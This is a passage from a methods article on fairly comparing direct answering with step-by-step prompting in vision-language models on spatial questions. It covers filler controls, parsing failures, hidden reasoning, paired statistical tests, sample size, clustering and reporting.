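The choice of reasoning prompt also affects scores. GThinker scored 59.57% with a generic request to think first, about three points less than with the prompt from its training. Vision-G1 scored 63.26% with its own prompt, higher than the 62.68% that the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored with direct answers. With the generic prompt, Vision-G1 fell below that baseline, to 62.06%.

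These custom prompts also contain instructions beyond the request to reason. With GThinker's prompt, the model must verify that the visual cues support its reasoning. With ViGoRL's, it must select the most relevant option when the answer is unclear. ViGoRL's instruction is reasonable for an ordinary test, but it discourages the correct answer when the image is plain grey and the correct option is "Cannot determine from the image".

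How to treat malformed output depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing a prompt for GThinker should count it as wrong, because it would be useless in practice. Someone studying whether reasoning helps should turn reasoning off with the model's built-in setting, if it has one, and report how many replies were malformed under each prompt. It also helps to report the average with and without any model that mostly failed to produce well-formed answers.

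### Extra text before the answer

Step-by-step reasoning can put up to several hundred tokens between the question and the answer, and those tokens could affect the answer regardless of their content. Zhang controlled for this with filler, neutral text of the same length as the rationale.

The position of the filler turned out to matter. A conversation consists of turns, and special markers show where each one ends. In the version described earlier, which left every model within 2.3 points of its direct accuracy, the filler had its own completed turn and the answer came in a new one. In another version, both were in the same turn. Zhang also moved the answer to a new turn after the real rationale. The table gives accuracy on the 2,850 spatial questions:

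| Model | Direct (%) | Filler, same turn (%) | Filler, closed turn (%) | Steps, same turn (%) | Steps, closed turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9 | 76.6 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6 | 87.0 | 88.7 | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.5 | 72.6 | 74.4 | 72.8 | 72.6 |
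| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

Filler in the same turn lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 9.3 points, and closing the turn first removed the loss. Zhang attributes losses like this to a shift in the model's preference for one option letter over the other.

The choice of control can change whether steps appear to help or hurt. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steps look 5.5 points better than filler in the same turn, but 4.5 points worse when both the filler and the steps have a closed turn. The closed-turn comparison is better because it removes the preference for a letter from both sides. Closing the turn hardly changed accuracy after real steps, so the turn format can't explain why steps did worse.

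Results from Phi-3.5-Vision happen to show the same problem. On 124 depth questions from the BLINK benchmark, the model wrote nothing after "Let's think step by step", yet its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.5%. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have wrongly attributed the drop to written reasoning.

An easy precaution against a model's preference for certain answer letters is to make each letter correct equally often and ask each question with the options in both orders. For yes/no questions, the correct answer should be "No" for half of the photographs. The filler test requires an open model or an interface that lets the user write an earlier reply for the model.

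### Replies that the software can't read

A program usually has to find the answer in each reply, and it can fail more often under one prompt than another. When Lee and colleagues scored competition mathematics with fixed rules, required formats lowered scores by an average of 10.1 points. With a language model as the judge, the loss was 6.6 points, so about a third of the original figure came from scoring.

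The fixed rules rejected "10%" when the expected answer was "10", and "864" when it was "864 in²". The rules rejected answers that the judge accepted in 3.3% of all free-text replies, 4.4% of all JSON replies and 10.5% of all Markdown replies. The reverse happened in about 0.1% of replies in every format. The rules were therefore too strict in every format, but much more so for Markdown.

Multiple-choice letters are easier to find. Lee and colleagues tried to read the required format and, if that failed, searched the reply for a letter, so that a correct answer with a missing bracket would not be marked wrong. Ismithdeen and colleagues checked their own software against human reading and found that it extracted the right letter from more than 99% of two models' replies.

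Even when fewer than 1% of replies fail, those failures can create a gap between two high scores. On Zhang's standard pairs of overlapping shapes, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.1% with direct answers and 100% with steps. Seven of its 800 direct replies failed or were unreadable, and Zhang counted those as wrong. Since 793 out of 800 is 99.1%, all the readable direct replies must have been correct.

A judge model solves some of these problems, but its instructions can favour one prompt. Kancheti and colleagues used a small language model to match each reply to an option without access to the correct answer. It agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o on a sample of replies. Its rules gave no credit to long replies without an explicit final choice, which mostly affects step-by-step prompting, or to replies such as "Cannot determine". If the same rules applied to the grey-image test, some correct replies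 may have counted as wrong, especially from ViGoRL, whose prompt calls for the text of the chosen option without its letter.

The remedy is to use the same scorer for every prompt, read a few dozen of the replies it rejects under each prompt, and report how many were unreadable. If 4% of the direct replies are unreadable, the true accuracy of direct answering could be up to four points higher than reported. With an open model, comparing the probabilities of the option letters always gives a readable answer, though the filler test shows that this method is also biased.

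### Equal budgets

Step-by-step prompting generates more tokens than a one-word answer, so when it scores higher, direct answering might have done as well with the same amount of computation. Kancheti et al. and Zhang gave each prompt one attempt per question, so the step-by-step prompts used more computation. This doesn't weaken their finding that step-by-step prompting often does worse on spatial questions, because more computation could only have helped the direct answers. The difference matters more in mathematics, where step-by-step prompting does better.

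With an equal token budget, the number of direct answers the model can give depends on whether it has to process the image again for each one. Suppose the image takes 1,229 tokens, the question 50 and the rationale 200. A step-by-step call then uses about 1,480 tokens and a direct call about 1,280, so the same total allows only one direct attempt. If the software can process the image once and draw many answers from it, the 200 tokens used for the rationale are enough for a hundred or more one-word answers.

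Sampling the same prompt a hundred times achieves little, however. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%, the majority will almost certainly be "Yes", which is also the answer you would get by taking the most probable word once. A vote is only useful when the attempts make different mistakes. The attempts could use different wordings, swap the order of the options or show a closer crop of the two objects.

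If three attempts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

of cases. If all three fail on the same photographs, accuracy stays at 80%. Real results should fall somewhere between, and probably nearer the lower figure, because a faint or hidden object is hard to see under any wording. The steps should get a vote too when the budget allows several rationales.

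The extra budget could also be used for a larger image. On Törtei and colleagues' puzzles, larger images improved GPT-5's accuracy much more than extra reasoning did, although they had sixteen times as many pixels.

### Reasoning hidden in the baseline

Closed models may still reason when given a direct-answer prompt. In Zhang's tests, they produced hidden reasoning on 51.7% to 100% of the "direct" calls, depending on the model and the questions. Comparing these calls with step-by-step prompting measures the effect of adding visible steps to hidden ones.

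Zhang therefore also ran the direct-answer prompt at the lowest reasoning setting that each company's interface accepted. The table shows results on the difficult drawings of overlapping shapes. The scores are d′, which measures how well a model's answers distinguish opposite depth orders. A model that guesses scores 0, and a general preference for "yes" doesn't raise the score.

| Model | Calls that still reasoned at the lowest setting | Direct, lowest setting (d′) | Direct, default setting (d′) | Steps (d′) |
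|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 29% | 2.77 | 2.72 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0% | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

For Qwen3.8-Max, steps look slightly better than the default direct answer but slightly worse than a direct answer without reasoning. DeepSeek shows the opposite pattern. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and whether steps look better or worse depends on which direct answer they are compared with. GPT-6-Astra is the only model here for which steps clearly beat both kinds of direct answer.

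The lowest setting doesn't always turn reasoning off. Claude still reasoned on 90% of these difficult drawings, compared with 22.8% of the easier ones, so the baseline got more help on the harder questions. Gemini-4-Argon's interface rejected a lower setting. Keeping only the calls without reasoning tokens wouldn't give a fair baseline either, because the model probably skips reasoning on the easier questions.

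The best available control is to run the direct prompt at the lowest and default reasoning settings and record the reasoning tokens for every call. If reasoning can't be turned off, the results can still help a user decide whether to request visible steps from that model, but they can't show whether reasoning itself helps.

### Conditions for the cup and the laptop

The following conditions separate most of these effects for the question "Is the cup behind the laptop?" They all use the same photographs, the same definition of "behind" and the same scorer. The steps and the output fields should cover the same judgements, such as one or two observations and then the spatial relation.

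| Condition | What comes before the answer | Compare it with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | nothing visible | – | this is the baseline |
| Filler | neutral text as long as the model's rationale, in a closed turn | direct | the effect of extra text, whatever it contains |
| Free steps | the model's own rationale, in a closed turn | filler | the effect of what the rationale contains |
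| Fields | a short form with "observations" and "relation" | free steps | the effect of the required format |
| Fields after free steps | the rationale, then the same form | fields | the benefit of reasoning before formatting |
| No image | a plain grey picture, with each prompt in turn | the same prompt with the photograph | how much the photograph adds to what the wording gives away |

Someone who only has to choose a prompt can start by comparing the direct answers with the free steps, each in its ordinary format. The other conditions are worth running when the two scores differ and the reason matters, for example when the user wants to know whether a better form would remove the loss.

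Every prompt needs to be tested with the grey picture, because answering in steps can help a model make better use of clues in the question. On the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 29.14% on grey images with direct answers and 39.08% with steps. On the real images, it scored 77.17% with direct answers and 75.92% with steps. The ten-point gain on grey images can't come from seeing better. A model may ignore clues in the question when the picture is clear, so guessing doesn't necessarily add ten points to its score on real images. But if steps raise the score by a few points on real photographs and by just as much on grey ones, the gain is poor evidence that they helped the model see where the cup is.

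## Measuring the difference between two prompts

Even a fair comparison can produce a gap by chance. Zhang gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 600 questions from CV-Bench about which of two objects is closer to the camera. The model scored 85.0% when it answered directly and 82.7% when it answered step by step, a difference of 14 questions. The strength of this evidence about step-by-step prompting depends on how many individual answers changed, which the two percentages don't show.

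### Comparing question by question

Both prompts ran on the same questions, so each question falls into one of four cells:

| | Right with steps | Wrong with steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with direct answer** | 454 | 56 |
| **Wrong with direct answer** | 42 | 48 |

The 454 questions that both prompts got right and the 48 that both got wrong don't show which prompt is better. The other 98 are the discordant items, which only one prompt got right. The step-by-step prompt was right on 42 of them and the other prompt on 56.

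The same two percentages would result if the step-by-step prompt had lost 14 correct answers and gained none. That would be strong evidence against it, because 14 changes rarely all go in the same direction by chance. A split of 56 to 42 could much more easily occur by chance.

McNemar's test makes this precise. Let b be the number of lost items and c the number gained. If the two prompts are equally good, each discordant item is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

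χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (56 − 42)² / 98 = 2.0

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here p is about 0.16, so two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 16% of the time.

This formula is an approximation. The exact test computes the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives about 0.19. In Python it is `binomtest(42, 98, 0.5)`. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used this function to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama. The exact test is safer with a few dozen discordant items or fewer, and it can also matter in large tests if the result is borderline. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with p = 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. Which side of 0.05 such a result falls on is a poor basis for a decision.

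A confidence interval is more informative than p, because it shows which differences are compatible with the data. With n questions, the 95% interval is

(c − b)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the difference is −2.3 ± 3.2 points, or about −5.6 to +0.9. Step-by-step prompting may lower this model's score on such questions by more than five points, or it may raise it slightly. The result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the prompts are equally good.

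Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a wider interval, from −6.5 to +1.8. Pairing narrows the interval here as much as having 1.7 times as many questions would, and it needs no extra data. In 40 comparisons between language models, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

The two prompts gave clearly different results on Phi-3.5-Vision. On the same 600 questions, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 53.3% when the model was prompted to answer step by step. It got 210 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 72 right that it had previously got wrong. The statistic is 67.5, and the interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −28 to −18 points. The 72 gains aren't a sign that steps sometimes helped, because they are about half of the 142 questions the model had got wrong,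 and random guessing between two options would also correct about half.

A smaller difference can be better supported than a larger one. On Zhang's difficult drawings of overlapping shapes, GPT-6-Astra scored 1.9 points higher with step-by-step prompting, a smaller change than the 2.3 points Qwen lost. But 14 of GPT-6-Astra's 576 answers changed from wrong to right and only 3 from right to wrong, and the exact test gives p = 0.013.

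### How many questions a test needs

A user can estimate the required number of questions before running the test. Let d be the share of items that are discordant and δ the true difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, d was about 16%. Detecting a difference of two points then takes 7.85 × (0.16 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 3,100 questions. The table also shows the numbers for a model whose answers change half as often:

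| True difference | Questions needed, 8% discordant | Questions needed, 16% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 2 points | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,400 |
| 5 points | 240 | 490 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. With 600 questions, 16% of them discordant, the test can reliably detect a difference of about 4.6 points, so it is not surprising that it did not confirm a loss of 2.3 points. A pilot with about 100 images gives a rough value for d. The value of δ should be the smallest difference that would change the user's choice of prompt.

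Software for comparing two separate groups is risky to use when both prompts are tested on the same questions. Kotawala shows that a common shortcut for adapting its output to such paired data gives only about half the required number of questions, 515 instead of 1,028 in one example.

Sample size also affects how to read published results. In the study of required formats by Lee and colleagues, 41 of 48 comparisons were significant on a 500-question test of competition mathematics, but only 7 of 48 were significant on a 198-question test of graduate-level science. If 20% of the science items were discordant, a test of that size could reliably detect only losses of about nine points or more. Many of the non-significant science results may therefore reflect real losses that were too small for the test to detect.

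*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal approximation, such as the one above, when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. With only 50 photographs of desks, it is better to report the discordant counts and the exact test, which is likely to detect only a very large difference.

### Questions that share an image

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. But a model's answers to questions about the same photograph tend to be right or wrong together, and so do its answers to two versions of one question with the options in opposite orders.

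Zhang's set of overlapping shapes has 800 questions, four about each of 200 pairs of pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 51.5% of the questions right when answering directly. Treating the questions as independent gives an interval of 48% to 55%. Zhang's interval, which accounts for questions sharing a pair, corresponds to 45% to 58%. It is almost twice as wide, probably because this model nearly always picked the lower shape as the nearer one and so got all four questions about a pair right or all four wrong.

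The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The software draws images at random, with replacement, and keeps all the questions about each image together. It computes the difference between the prompts in this sample, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. On the CV-Bench depth questions, this gave Zhang an interval of −5.5 to +0.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost the same as the interval from the simple formula, so clustering made little difference there.

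Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses a formula for clustered standard errors instead. On one set of reading questions, where many questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For planning, there is a simple approximation called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

Here m is the number of questions per image and r is the correlation between their paired differences. With four questions per photograph and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so 600 questions give about as much information as 316 independent ones. Adding questions about new photographs therefore improves precision more than adding the same number about existing ones.

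### Running the prompts again

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports two runs of Opus 5 on a group of 18 flawed items. The model rejected 9 items in the first run and 8 in the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. Some discordant items in any comparison of prompts come from this variation, not from the prompts.

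Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, doesn't fully prevent this. When Zhang regenerated rationales at temperature zero, the text differed on 36% to 80% of the Synthetic Depth items, depending on the model, because variations in how the software grouped the calculations caused tiny rounding differences. Step-by-step accuracy changed by as much as 3.6 points, while the direct answers stayed almost the same. A single run of a step-by-step prompt can therefore be misleading even when the direct baseline is stable.

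Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If a model always gives its most probable answer, a 60% chance of answering a question correctly becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. In Miller's example, this triples the variation between questions, which repeated runs cannot remove.

A better approach is to run each prompt several times, average the scores for each question, and use the differences between these averages in the paired comparison. In Miller's example, two runs reduce the variance of a score by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Direct answers often need only one run if the software can read the probability of the correct option.

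*DRBENCHER* (2026) instead takes the majority vote of three runs for each question and applies McNemar's test to the votes. This is simple, but the accuracy of a vote may differ from the accuracy of the single reply a user will get. Counting five runs of 600 questions as 3,000 independent questions would make the interval far too narrow. The same applies to several wordings of one question, which is why *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

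### Many models, many tasks

Someone who compares two equally good prompts in 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05.

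The evidence for GPT-6-Astra's gain on the difficult drawings looks weaker after this correction. Zhang tested six closed models on them, and multiplying the p-value of 0.013 by six gives about 0.08. The gain may well be real, but it was the most striking of six results, so a new set of drawings would test it better.

Researchers who run dozens of tests often use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Zhang applied it to 60 tests, and 52 of the 53 initially significant effects remained significant.

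If formats had no effect, about seven of the 144 comparisons by Lee and colleagues would be significant by chance, split evenly between gains and losses. Chance can't explain the 72 losses they found, but it could explain the 4 gains, which they attribute instead to quirks of particular models.

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it covers every test, including those that found no significant difference. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* is a good example. It applies Holm's method both to the 28 comparisons that the researchers had specified in writing before collecting the main data and to all 40, including those they added later. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can run every pairwise comparison and correct for all of them at once.

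### When an average hides opposite effects

A difference close to zero can mean that steps changed little, or that they helped with some questions and hurt with others. Zhang set aside 767 questions about photographs, and none of seven small open models changed significantly on the full set. InternVL3-8B gained 1.3 points, which is ten questions. This is where the ten came from:

| Task | Questions | Direct (%) | With steps (%) | Net change in right answers |
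|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK, spatial relation | 143 | 88.8 | 84.6 | −6 |
| BLINK, relative depth | 124 | 80.6 | 76.6 | −5 |
| 3DSRBench, closer | 100 | 82.0 | 78.0 | −4 |
| 3DSRBench, in front | 100 | 67.0 | 64.0 | −3 |
| 3DSRBench, left | 100 | 29.0 | 33.0 | +4 |
| 3DSRBench, above | 100 | 60.0 | 67.0 | +7 |
| 3DSRBench, height | 100 | 52.0 | 69.0 | +17 |
| All | 767 | 67.4 | 68.7 | +10 |

With about a hundred questions per task, most of these changes could be due to chance in any single model. Averaging over eight open models makes the pattern clearer. Step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on relative depth (interval −10.4 to −4.0) and by 4.4 on BLINK's spatial relations, and raised it by 8.6 on height (+4.1 to +13.4). A rough calculation from Zhang's intervals suggests that these three effects would remain significant after Holm's correction over the seven tasks, but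 that the gains of 5.4 points on "above" and 3.5 on "left" probably would not.

Zhang had not planned the depth comparison in advance, and the intervals describe only these eight models, so a ninth could behave differently. Still, for someone who wants to know whether the cup is behind the laptop, the loss on depth matters more than the average, which depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. With more height questions and fewer depth questions, the same models would have appeared to benefit from steps.

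Evaluators should choose the task groups before looking at the results, and make each group large enough to test by itself. Someone who searches the results afterwards for a group where one prompt does better will nearly always find one.

### What to report

A reader can check a comparison of two prompts if the report contains the following items. The right-hand column fills them in for Zhang's test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

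| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact prompts | direct: the question, then "Answer: ("; steps: "Let's think step by step.", up to 512 tokens, then "Answer: (" |
| Number of questions | 600 from CV-Bench, on depth |
| Both accuracies | 85.0% direct, 82.7% with steps |
| Both discordant counts | 56 lost, 42 gained |
| Difference and 95% interval | −2.3 points, −5.5 to +0.7, resampling whole images |
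| Results by task | −2.5 on planar relations, −2.3 on depth, −2.5 on distance, −5.4 on drawn positions, −7.6 on drawn depth |
| Tokens used | 75 per rationale on average, none for direct answers |
| Unparsed outputs | none, because the test compares the probabilities of the option letters |
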